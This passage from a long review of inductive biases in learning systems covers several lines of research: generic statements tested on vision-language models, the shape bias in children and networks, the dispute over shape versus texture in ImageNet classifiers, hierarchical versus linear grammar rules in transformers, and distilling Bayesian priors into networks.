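The score was also lower on the cue conflicts when the training pairs did distinguish the two cues. With the similarity measure based on people's choices, it fell from 0.80 to 0.85 on a balanced test to 0.63 to 0.67 on the cue conflicts. With the measure based on text, it fell by 0.03 to 0.05. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are entangled in the models' activity. This is good evidence that the part they found does not encode membership alone. But similarity also explains many of the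 models' ordinary mistakes, so some of the drop may be because the cue conflicts are harder questions.

A list of birds is therefore not enough to predict how a model will generalise a new fact about birds. The model may extend the fact less to penguins than to robins, and may also extend it somewhat to bees.

### Bears, all bears and some bears

The wording of a fact also affects how far people extend it. "All bears have the T9 hormone" covers every bear, while "some bears have the T9 hormone" leaves open whether a particular bear has it. "Bears have the T9 hormone" is a generic statement, a claim about the kind that doesn't specify how many of its members have the hormone.

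Generic statements tolerate exceptions. An unfriendly dog does little to change someone's belief that dogs are friendly. Whether people accept a generic statement may depend little on how common the property is, but people who hear a new one usually infer that the property is common. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015), in *Children's developing intuitions about the truth conditions and implications of novel generics*, give the example "parrots carry psittacosis". Someone who had never heard of this disease would reasonably conclude that most parrots carry it.

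No known language has a special marker for generic statements. English often uses a plural without an article for them, but "mosquitoes are torturing me" is about particular mosquitoes, while "a goldfish has a bad memory" is generic despite its singular noun. A learner therefore has to work out from context whether a statement is generic.

Gelman, Star and Flukes (2002), in *Children's Use of Generics in Inductive Inferences*, told children and adults that "all bears", "bears" or "some bears" had a new property, then asked whether a particular bear had it. Participants extended the property most often after "all bears", less often after the generic "bears", and least often after "some bears". Children as young as four distinguished the three statements, but they interpreted generics differently from adults.

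*Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) repeated this experiment with vision-language models, which accept images and text. The children had taken two pretests to check that they could recognise the animals and understood "all" and "some". Padmanabhan and colleagues gave equivalent pretests to ten models with about 2 to 8 billion weights.

The first pretest covered 1,222 categories of animals and objects, with five photographs of each. For a photograph of an aardvark, for instance, the model had to answer "yes" when asked whether the image contained an aardvark and "no" when asked about a cougar, a panda and stained glass. A model passed a category only if it answered all 20 questions about it correctly. The pass rate ranged from 15% to 66%.

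The questions with the answer "no" were needed to show that much of LLaVA-1.5's success on the questions with the answer "yes" came from a tendency to say "yes". The model, which had the lowest pass rate, recognised what was in all five photographs for 97.5% of the categories, but correctly rejected the similar alternatives in all five for only 26.6%.

The second pretest used pictures and short word problems about groups of objects. In one problem, 12 of 20 blocks are red and 8 are blue, so the model should agree that some are red but not that all are. Most models managed this in text, but in a case that looks easier, where all 20 blocks were red, many often denied that all of them were. Only the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL were almost perfect in every condition. Qwen2.5-VL was not, although it had the highest pass rate in the first pretest.

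The main experiment used only these two models, because the other eight could have given misleading results. A model that tends to answer "no" to questions about "all" might also answer "no" when asked whether one bear has a property that all bears have, and that answer would be weak evidence about how it reasons about kinds.

The main experiment used 50 categories of living things and 50 of other objects, and both models had passed a test on every category. The properties were invented, and some sounded scientific. In one version, the model saw a photograph and had to say whether "this bear" had the property. In the other, it received only text, with a question about "my bear".

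Both models gave "yes" the highest average probability after "all", a lower one after the generic statement, and the lowest after "some". The order was the same with and without photographs. The second pretest had already shown that these models could tell "all" from "some", so the main new finding is that generic statements fell between them, as they do for people.

Both models extended generic statements less for objects than for living things. Nobody seems to have tested people on objects in this design, so it is unclear whether people would do the same. *Differences in Preschoolers' and Adults' Use of Generics* (Brandone and Gelman, 2008) notes that people commonly produce more generic statements about animals than about artefacts. The models may have learned this difference from text.

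To see how the models represented the statements, Padmanabhan and colleagues gave them the premises without a question. They added a second wording for each type of statement: "every bear" for "all bears", "certain bears" for "some bears", and "a bear" for the generic "bears". They then reduced the models' internal activity at the end of each sentence to the two dimensions in which it varied most.

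In the early layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, the six wordings were largely mixed together. From about layer 13 of 36, wordings with similar meanings moved closer together, and the grouping was clearest around layer 18. "Every bear" ended up with "all bears", and "a bear" with "bears", which grammar alone would not predict, since "every bear" and "a bear" are both singular.

This analysis is weaker evidence than the experiment by Rodriguez and colleagues, because Padmanabhan and colleagues did not change the models' activity and check whether the answers changed. They acknowledge that the analysis cannot show that the models use these groupings when they answer. Looking at only a few dimensions can also give a misleading picture of what a model represents.

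### What agreement with people shows

Even when a property is blank, a model may have learned that robins and sparrows are alike from the properties they share, from sentences stating that both are birds, or from text in which people reason from one to the other. All three would produce similar answers, so agreement with people is evidence about which generalisations a model prefers, but much weaker evidence about how it came to prefer them. The experiments with invented things address how models acquire these preferences, but they cannot show whether a model groups real animals as people do.

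Padmanabhan and colleagues note that their models trained on orders of magnitude more data than any person encounters. They still see some value in comparing them with people, citing a working hypothesis that two systems that solve the same difficult problem probably solve it in similar ways where it matters. Matching the order of people's three average probabilities is a weak test of this, because a model could do so just by learning how often people say "yes" after each wording. A match across many conflicting cases would be more convincing.

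A model may also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with categories, and pretests help with this problem. The results for GPT-3.5 show how much it can matter. In an earlier evaluation, Han and colleagues had presented each pair of arguments in both orders, and GPT-3.5 appeared to follow similarity, typicality and specificity. When they presented each pair in only one order, most of this success disappeared.

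The two models that passed the pretests belong to the same family, and the main experiment used only categories that both recognised perfectly. The order of "all", generic and "some" may not hold for other models or for things that a model recognises less reliably. GPT-4's failure on non-monotonicity is also limited evidence about current models, which are several generations newer.

People change how they group animals to suit the property they are reasoning about. Rodriguez and colleagues note that bears and whales are likely to share a fact about arteries because both are mammals, but tigers and eagles might share a habit of studying their food before attacking because both are predators. Blank properties are also limited because a word like "daxable" gives no hint of which grouping is relevant. Testing a model with such words can reveal the grouping it uses by default, but to predict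 how it will generalise a real fact, a developer would still have to check whether it uses a different grouping for diseases, habits or anatomy.

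## Extending a new name by shape or by texture

Psychologists use new names, much as they use blank properties, to find out how children group objects by default. An adult shows a child an unfamiliar object, says "This is a dax", and asks which of three other objects is also a dax. One matches the first object in shape, one in colour and one in texture. By about age two, children usually choose the one with the same shape. This preference is called the shape bias, and it helps children learn a noun from a single example.

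Children can acquire the bias through teaching. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) discusses a 2002 experiment in which psychologists taught 17-month-olds invented names for four categories over about eight weeks. Each category had two objects with the same shape but different sizes, colours and textures. The children then chose the object with the same shape 88% of the time when tested on the names they had learned, and 70% of the time when tested on a new name for an object of a new shape, where guessing would give 33%. In a second experiment the figures were 66% and 65%. Children that age don't normally pass the test with new names.

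The children had never seen the new shape, so they could not have answered by remembering the eight objects. They must have learned something about categories in general.

### Learning what categories have in common

Kemp and colleagues call this sort of knowledge an overhypothesis, a term they take from Goodman. An overhypothesis is abstract knowledge that determines which more specific hypotheses a learner considers. In Goodman's example, someone empties several bags and finds that each contains only black marbles or only white ones. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. One marble alone is weak evidence about a bag's contents, but the earlier bags make it reasonable to expect that the other marbles in the new bag are black too.

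Kemp and colleagues turned this into a statistical model with several levels. The lowest level describes the mix of colours in each bag. The next level has two quantities: β is the average mix across all bags, and α measures how mixed individual bags tend to be. If α is small, each bag is nearly uniform. Suppose someone has drawn *n* marbles from a bag, and nₖ of them had colour *k*. For given values of α and β, the probability that the next marble has colour *k* is

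(nₖ + αβₖ) / (n + α)

If two colours are equally common and the first marble drawn from a bag is black, the next is black with probability 0.55 if α = 10, 0.75 if α = 1, and 0.95 if α = 0.1. The model learns α from the earlier bags. After 20 uniform bags, it predicts that 99% of the marbles in the new bag are black. A version that cannot learn α predicts only 75%, whatever the earlier bags contained.

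To get the shape bias, we replace bags with categories and give shape, colour and texture a separate α each. A rough calculation shows why eight objects, two from each of four categories, can be enough to learn the bias. Suppose there are ten equally common shapes. Two objects from the same category then have the same shape with probability (1 + α/10)/(1 + α), which is 0.92 if α = 0.1 and 0.18 if α = 10. Four matching pairs are therefore about 650 times as probable with the smaller α. If there are also ten equally common colours, and the two objects in each category differ in colour, these colour differences are 10,000 times as probable with the larger α. The learner concludes that categories are uniform in shape and mixed in colour.

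The model also predicts that 64 examples would teach the bias best if they were two from each of 32 categories, since that split makes it most confident that categories are uniform. One example from each of 64 categories gives no evidence about whether members of a category are alike, and 32 examples from each of two categories give evidence about only those two.

A puddle and a smear of paint are both called paint despite their different shapes, and before the age of three children appear to know that the names of substances follow material rather than shape. Kemp and colleagues extended the model so that it could sort categories into broader kinds, each with its own α and β, without being given the number of kinds. After two examples from each of two object categories and two substance categories, the model extended a new solid object's name by shape and a new non-solid substance's name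 by material.

The model still had a bias from the outset, because it treated shape, colour and texture as separate and could classify a new shape as a shape. Kemp and colleagues also fixed in advance the level that determined its prior on α, although changing this level made little difference to the results. The model fails to explain why children who had the same lessons without hearing any names did not extend new categories by shape. It predicts that they would, provided they understood which objects belonged together.

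### Small networks and a few examples

Kemp and colleagues specified the levels of their model by hand. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) tested whether ordinary networks could acquire the shape bias from similarly small amounts of data. Their first network had a hidden layer of 30 units and 60 input units, 20 each for shape, colour and texture. Every shape, colour and texture was a random pattern of ones and zeros. The network learned to name objects by shape, while colours and textures varied at random.

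To test the network on a new name, Feinman and Lake showed it an object with a new shape, colour and texture, then three objects that each matched it in one of these respects. They counted the match that produced the most similar hidden activity as the network's choice. Before training, the network chose the three matches about equally often. Feinman and Lake used a shape score of 0.7 as the threshold for a substantial shape bias.

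They then repeated the experiment with a small convolutional network and images of coloured polygons. Each score below is an average over ten training runs:

| Network | Categories | Examples of each | Score for shape on new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes as separate inputs | 2 | 6 | 0.71 |
| Attributes as separate inputs | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Convolutional, images | 4 | 12 | 0.70 |
| Convolutional, images | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
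| Convolutional, images | 32 | 3 | 0.74 |

The first network therefore needed only 12 objects, compared with eight for the children, who also had experience from outside the laboratory. The convolutional network needed at least 48. Its task was harder because it had to learn to extract shape from an image as well as learn that shape mattered.

The network's bias depended on how the objects were named. When Feinman and Lake named objects by colour, the convolutional network developed a colour bias, and two categories with three examples each were enough. The amount of data needed also depended on the attribute, and colour is easier to learn because a single pixel can reveal it.

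Feinman and Lake stored texture in a separate image channel because an untrained network already favoured shape when texture was drawn onto the object's surface. Otherwise, they could have mistaken this initial bias for one the network had learned.

In children, the shape bias tends to develop as vocabulary growth speeds up. To look for the same link in convolutional networks, Feinman and Lake trained 20 of them on names for shapes, colours and textures in roughly the proportions found in children's early vocabulary. Within each network, increases in shape choices correlated with increases in the number of object names learned, at 0.53 on average, compared with 0.75 in a study of eight children. Across networks, the average increases correlated at 0.76, compared with 0.81 across the children. Training on shape-based names could strengthen the bias and improve word learning separately, so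 these correlations don't show that the bias speeds up word learning. A better test, which Feinman and Lake propose as future work, would be to give some networks the bias first and compare how fast they then learn new names.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Many large image classifiers train on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with about 1,200 examples of each of 1,000 categories. In these photographs, shape and texture usually indicate the same category, since things shaped like cats also have fur. A network can therefore learn to use either cue or both. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported that ImageNet-trained networks had a shape bias, but it tested shape against colour rather than texture.

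In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and four networks on images that combined the shape from one image with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these cue-conflict images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 images of textures, using style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. All four networks classified the original images correctly. Ten people saw each cue-conflict image for a fifth of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons, such as a cat, a bottle or a truck. Their instructions didn't mention shape or texture.

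The shape bias in this test is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. It was 96% for people but only 17% to 43% for the four networks, including 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained the same architecture on a version of ImageNet in which every photograph was repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The network's shape bias rose to 81%, so the architecture does not make a preference for texture inevitable. Ordinary ImageNet may encourage that preference because a network can classify many of its photographs without using an object's outline. A modified ResNet-50 that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but for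 only 10% of the repainted ones.

Later work changed the preference in other ways. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), a ResNet-50 trained on images that imitated how children's sight develops had a higher shape bias than any other model tested. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that image models trained with guidance from language shifted towards shape.

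### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the test pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. Style transfer carried over colours and pieces of outline along with texture. It also spread the texture over the background, so networks that pool evidence from the whole image had more texture than shape to use. People answered by clicking on icons that showed little more than outlines. Burgert and colleagues suggest, without having measured the effect, that these icons may have led people to match shapes when they were unsure.

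*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) provides direct evidence for the problem with backgrounds. It removed the background texture and left the object unchanged, which raised the shape bias of ordinary networks by about as much as training on repainted images had. Since the networks were the same, the increase cannot mean that they had become better at recognising shapes.

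The score also doesn't measure how often a model recognises either the shape or the texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2% has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20%. In practice, when convolutional networks could choose from all their ImageNet labels, they named the shape on only 4% of the cue-conflict images, on average, the texture on 21%, and neither on about three-quarters.

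Kim and colleagues made a new set of images with clearer cues and used it to test how well models recognise shape and texture separately. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the original set and 0.49 on the new one. Recognising each cue separately is a different task from choosing between them, so we can't tell from the new figure which cue the network would favour if the two conflicted on equal terms.

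### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues proposed measuring how much accuracy a model loses when one cue is weakened. They took 800 photographs from 16 categories and altered them in four ways. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape. A 6 by 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written category names instead of icons.

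The table shows how much of its original accuracy each kept:

| | Less global shape | Less local shape | Less texture | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when local shape was disrupted than when texture was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. With a modern training recipe, which used more varied image alterations and a longer schedule, the same architecture kept more than twice as much accuracy when local shape was disrupted. Training alone may not reduce this reliance enough in every design, since EfficientNet, another convolutional network, remained very sensitive to local shape.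 CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people.

The researchers counted a network's answer only if the network gave that category a probability above one half. When they accepted the most probable category instead, the basic ResNet-50 kept 36% rather than 28%, though the overall pattern stayed the same. They also acknowledge that shuffling creates artificial edges and resembles some of the alterations used in training. The modern recipe's advantage may therefore partly come from training on similar images.

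The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted texture with the global shape of an object, and counted a picture of many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues would classify some of what Geirhos and colleagues called texture as local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that depends heavily on small details and much less on how those details are arranged.

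The cue that matters most also varies with what the images show. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with the same basic procedure on five datasets from each of three fields. Networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape. Those trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. Those trained on satellite images depended more on texture than the others did, probably because fields and residential areas have characteristic patterns but no characteristic outline. Even within ImageNet, where networks generally relied more on local shape than on texture, 12% of categories did not fit that pattern. A developer who has measured which cues a network uses in photographs therefore cannot assume that a network of the same design trained on satellite images will rely on the same ones.

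### A reply about unequal damage

A larger drop in accuracy need not mean greater reliance, because one alteration may simply destroy more information than another. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described each image by a fixed set of simple visual features and calculated the ratio *J* of the variation between categories to the variation within them. Their measure of damage is

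1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

If an alteration reduces *J* from 2 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. They then compared two alterations at similar levels of damage: blurring, which reduces texture, and bending the image along a grid, which distorts shape. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blurring than under bending, the reverse of the earlier ranking.

This is a good objection to comparing the raw drops, but it does not establish that the networks rely more on texture. Blurring also damages outlines. In a check at one typical setting, it reduced a measure of edge survival to 0.57 of its original value, while bending left both measures of texture above 0.8. Some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may therefore be a loss of shape. They also used different alterations from Burgert and colleagues, and bending an image may leave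 an ear recognisable where cutting it up would not. They acknowledge that their measure of damage also depends on the chosen features.

Whether convolutional networks rely more on shape or on texture seems to depend on how the experimenter removes each cue. It is clearer that some models tolerate losing either cue better than others. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, vision transformers generally kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks did, although the two groups of models were also trained differently.

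### What each measure can forecast

The cue-conflict test measures preference, meaning which cue a model follows when two cues disagree. The suppression test measures reliance, meaning how much worse the model does when it has less of one cue. A model can prefer a cue without relying on it. Suppose a classifier gives a category 3 points for matching texture and 2 for matching shape, and chooses the category with the most points. A cat with elephant skin gets 3 points for "elephant" and 2 for "cat", so the classifier follows texture in every conflict. But if we remove the texture from an ordinary photograph of a cat, "cat" still wins by 2 points to 0, so the classifier loses no accuracy.

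A classifier can also favour shape when the cues conflict and still need texture. Suppose shape now gets 3 points and texture 2, and the classifier must also tell cats from foxes, whose outlines it can't distinguish. It will follow shape when an image combines a cat's outline with an elephant's skin, but without texture it can't tell a cat from a fox. How much a model relies on a cue depends on which categories it has to tell apart, as well as on how it weighs the cues.

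People show the same gap between the two measures. When an image's shape and texture suggested different categories and people chose one of the two, they chose shape 96% of the time. But they lost only 3% of their accuracy when photographs were cut into a 3 by 3 grid and the pieces were shuffled.

Preference therefore better predicts how a model will classify something that combines familiar cues in a new way, such as a knitted elephant, while reliance better predicts what will happen when a cue is missing, for example in fog or in a greyscale photograph. Confusing the two could lead to a wrong prediction about the ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues trained on repainted images. It strongly preferred shape, and blurring removes fine texture but leaves the outline, yet blurring affected it more than it affected the ordinary network. It withstood almost every other distortion better. Geirhos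 and colleagues suggest that it had come to rely on sharp edges, which are common in paintings.

A network's preference for shape or texture is also a poor guide to its overall accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that ResNet-50 networks with a stronger preference for texture on the original cue-conflict images were more accurate on ImageNet when only the training differed, but that networks that preferred shape were more accurate when only the architecture differed. The ability to recognise each cue in the new images was a more consistent guide, and more accurate ResNet-50 networks tended to be better at recognising both.

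### The dax task for vision-language models

Unlike the cue-conflict and suppression tests, the child's task involves a new name. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) adapted that task for five vision-language models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They generated images of 90 things, some familiar, some hybrids such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, and some entirely new. They gave each thing an invented name, then altered its image step by step, for example by deforming the shape or changing the texture. Models and people saw the original and an altered version, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have the same name.

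When extending a new name, people and the models both rated changes of shape as less acceptable than changes of texture, but the models accepted many altered objects that people rejected. In a separate test, the models had to supply the name themselves, and they used the invented names least for familiar objects. This resembles children's reluctance to accept a second name for something they can already name.

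Ten steps of deformation may change an object more than ten steps towards a slimy surface, so the comparison between shape and texture has the same weakness that Jiang and colleagues identified in the suppression test. The comparison between models and people is more reliable because both judged the same pairs of images. When used to label new things, these models will probably apply a name too widely, even where they use the same features as people.

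## Two grammatical rules that fit the same sentences

Experiments with grammar can be cleaner than experiments with photographs, where shape and texture are hard to separate. We can state two rules exactly, train a network on sentences where they give the same answer, and test it on sentences where they give different ones.

### A sentence that separates the rules

English turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary, a helping verb such as "does" or "don't", to the front. "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" If a sentence has two auxiliaries, a learner has to know which one to move. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, wherever it appears.

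The rules agree on "The newts do see my yak who does fly", because the main clause's auxiliary, "do", is also the first auxiliary in the sentence. They disagree when a relative clause interrupts the main clause, as in "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". The first auxiliary is "don't", so the linear rule gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" But "that don't dance" only describes the zebras. The main clause is "your zebras do chuckle", so the hierarchical rule gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?"

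The linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that children rarely hear questions of this second type, yet all learn the hierarchical rule. He concluded that people have an innate bias towards hierarchical rules. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and they still dispute both the claim about what children hear and the conclusion.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, used the same contrast to measure the biases of neural networks. Their networks learned two tasks together, copying a statement and turning it into a question:

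| Sentence type | Example | Copying | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relative clause | The newts do see my yak by the zebra | training | training |
| Relative clause on the object | The newts do see my yak who does fly | training | training |
| Relative clause on the subject | The newts who don't fly do see my yak | training | held out |

The score is the percentage of held-out questions that a network begins with the main clause's auxiliary. Most networks began almost all questions with one of the two auxiliaries, so a score near 100% indicates the hierarchical rule and a score near 0% the linear one.

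### Recurrent and tree-structured networks

McCoy and colleagues worked mainly with recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update an internal state after each word. They varied both the unit that performs the update and the form of attention, a mechanism for looking back at earlier states while producing the output.

They also used a second task, putting sentences into the present tense. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "my zebra by the yaks swims", because the subject is "zebra". A linear rule that makes the verb agree with the most recent noun gives "swim". The table shows the median score over 100 random seeds for some of the designs:

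| Network | Questions | Present tense |
|---|---|---|
| Gated recurrent unit (GRU), no attention | 1% | 4% |
| GRU, attention by location | 78% | 0% |
| Simple recurrent unit, attention by content | 64% | 0% |
| GRU, no attention, brackets marking the phrases | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-structured, correct trees | 99% | 94% |
| Tree-structured, wrong trees | 5% | 7% |

Two of the recurrent designs usually followed the hierarchical rule for questions, but both followed the linear rule for tense. They therefore had no general bias towards hierarchy, and McCoy and colleagues could not say what bias these designs did have. Details with no obvious link to grammar also affected the results. With attention by location, long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), another recurrent design, scored 5% on questions, but 43% after a change that kept their internal values within fixed bounds. Unbounded values make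 it easier for a network to count words, and counting words makes it easier to follow a rule about their order.

The tree-structured networks combined words into phrases in an order the researchers supplied. They followed the hierarchical rule on both tasks, but only if the trees were correct. They learned the linear rule equally well when the training data required it, so their structure did not force them to follow the hierarchical one. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may require built-in syntactic structure, at least for a learner that has only text.

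### Longer training and more words to predict

Early studies of transformers seemed to support this conclusion. But Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, found that those studies had stopped training too soon, when accuracy on ordinary test sentences levelled off. At that point, average accuracy on the held-out questions was below 40%. After 300,000 training steps it had risen to somewhat under 90%, although nobody had given the transformers any trees.

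The result depended on the number of layers. Murty and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers, using ten seeds for each depth, and intermediate depths were the only ones at which most seeds succeeded. They also measured how closely a tree-structured computation could approximate each transformer's computation. The trees they recovered from all the transformers were close to the correct ones, but the transformers at the depth that generalised best had the most tree-like computation.

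Long training was only part of the explanation. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that the earlier studies had also used a different training objective. The models in those studies learned to predict the question from the statement, whereas Murty and colleagues' models had to predict every word of the statement as well. In one example with 21 words and punctuation marks, errors on only the last 10 count under the first objective, while errors on all 21 count under the second.

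Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, with five seeds each. Predicting every word was the only objective that gave high scores on all five, with an average of about 75% on English questions. Training the other models for as long did not close the gap on that task. One alternative used the same kind of transformer and differed only in ignoring errors on the statement. With 12 layers, it reached 60% on English questions, and suitable versions of it did as well as predicting every word on German questions and passive sentences. Predicting the statement therefore helps, but isn't always necessary.

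A likely reason is that predicting a statement requires more grammar than copying it. After "my walrus by the yaks", the next word should be "does", not "do", and a network can predict this only by identifying the subject. A network that copies the sentence can read the word from its input.

### When the hierarchical rule is simpler

The linear rule looks simpler, so it is surprising that the transformers eventually follow the hierarchical one. Ahuja and colleagues suggest comparing the grammars' simplicity across everything the model has to predict. A grammar that generates whole sentences may be simpler with hierarchical phrases, even if the rule for moving an auxiliary is not.

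They tested this on a task in which the model predicts the form of a verb from the words before it. For each candidate grammar G, they calculated

log p(G | D) = log p(G) + log p(D | G) + constant

The first term is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules. The second measures how well the grammar fits the data D. Leaving out the constant, which is the same for every grammar, the results were:

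| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 sentence types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −220 |
| List of memorised sentences | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −311 |
| Any word after any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the linear grammar fits slightly better but needs many more rules, so the hierarchical grammar has the highest total score. With only 12 types, the grammar that allows any word after any other scores highest. In line with these scores, transformers trained on 50,000 sentences from the 120-type set followed the hierarchical rule, while those trained on 50,000 from the 12-type set showed no preference between the two rules.

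This prediction uses only the training data, but the evidence for it comes from two datasets and a handful of candidate grammars. Like the results on random networks, it may also depend on the language used to define simplicity. Ahuja and colleagues found that the comparisons held when they varied how strongly the first term penalised extra symbols and rules, but they did not try an entirely different way of describing grammars.

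### The influence of other sentences

The training set contains no question that separates the two rules, but its copying examples include sentences like "The newts who don't fly do see my yak". Linguists call this structure centre embedding, because one clause interrupts another. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested how much these sentences matter. They changed only the statements to be copied and trained a transformer on each version with 50 seeds.

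Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. When all the statements had centre embedding, the models strongly favoured that rule. The questions had not changed, so this is good evidence that the bias came from the statements. Similarly, McCoy and colleagues had earlier found that one of their recurrent networks generalised hierarchically on the tense task after it also trained on questions. They suspected that incidental examples of verb agreement in the question data were responsible.

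The transformers had no built-in trees, so the data supplied what McCoy and colleagues had thought the architecture must supply. But the data weren't enough for every learner, since the original recurrent networks had also seen centre-embedded statements. We think the objective and the data work together. Tracking the main clause helps to predict words in centre-embedded statements, and an objective that requires predicting every word rewards the network for tracking it.

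Qin and colleagues then mixed statements with and without centre embedding. Every run still scored perfectly on ordinary test sentences, but on the held-out questions some runs swung between high and low scores during training. To measure this instability, they tested each model every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the change from one test to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Here Accₜ is the score at test *t*, and |T| is the number of tests. A model that alternates between 30% and 70% has a value of 0.4, and one that stays at either level has a value of 0.

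The stable runs all ended at 100% or 0%. With some mixtures, such as one in which 10% of the statements lacked centre embedding, runs with different seeds ended with opposite rules. Qin and colleagues think this competition also explains the delay that Murty and colleagues observed, because models trained without competing data learned one rule straight away.

Ahuja and colleagues found signs of the competition inside a single network. Partway through training, one model scored 30% on the held-out questions. Switching off some of its attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, left a smaller network that scored 100%. Switching off a different selection left one that scored 0% but still handled ordinary sentences perfectly. The researchers found neither rule when they applied the same procedure to networks with random weights.

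The result also depended on how many different sentence structures the centre-embedded statements had. With fewer than 5, models memorised the structures and applied neither rule generally. With 5 to 20 they were unstable, and with at least 50 they reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

### Giving a network a chosen prior

In all these experiments, the bias was a by-product of the architecture, the objective or the data. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; *Nature Communications*, 2025), McCoy and Griffiths instead tried to choose a bias and train it into a network.

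Their method has three steps. They first define a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The prior gives higher probability to languages whose rules combine fewer basic operations. They then draw many languages from this prior. Finally, the network goes through meta-learning, which here means finding starting weights from which it can learn a new language quickly:

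1. Copy the network and train the copy on some strings from one language.
2. Test the copy on other strings from the same language.
3. Adjust the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would do better on the test.
4. Repeat with another language.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the resulting network on 56 formal languages that had not appeared in the meta-learning. A standard network needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian program designed for such languages to reach the same score. The network with the distilled prior needed about as many as the Bayesian program and learned each language in at most two and a half minutes, while the Bayesian program took between one minute and seven days.

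This speed made it possible to train the network on real text, 8.5 million words that English-speaking parents had said to their children. McCoy and Griffiths measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if there were 20 equally likely next words. The distilled prior lowered perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67 on the full text. It helped more when data were scarce, lowering the perplexity of a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text from 57.4 to 51.2.

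The prior also had more specific effects. One operation used to build the formal languages was unlimited repetition, and the network with the prior coped better with English sentences that stack phrases, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Another operation allowed a string to contain two copies of the same sequence, and the network's predictions improved more when a sentence was repeated. Compared with the small overall gain, these effects are better evidence that the chosen bias carried over to English, and not just a better starting point.

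*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that McCoy and Griffiths's network acquired a Bayesian prior. A prior in the usual sense keeps influencing which hypothesis the learner selects, however long it trains. Meta-learning only changes the network's starting weights, and McCoy and Griffiths then trained it for just 6 to 15 passes through small datasets. When Well and colleagues trained it for longer, it began to overfit.

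They also object that the score considered only the 25 most frequent strings. In one test language, every string has *n* As followed by *n* Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, the longest with *n* = 16, the network had a perfect score. But it correctly predicted where a string should end only up to *n* = 38, or *n* = 45 after training on 100,000 strings. The Bayesian program had learned the rule itself, which applies to any *n*.

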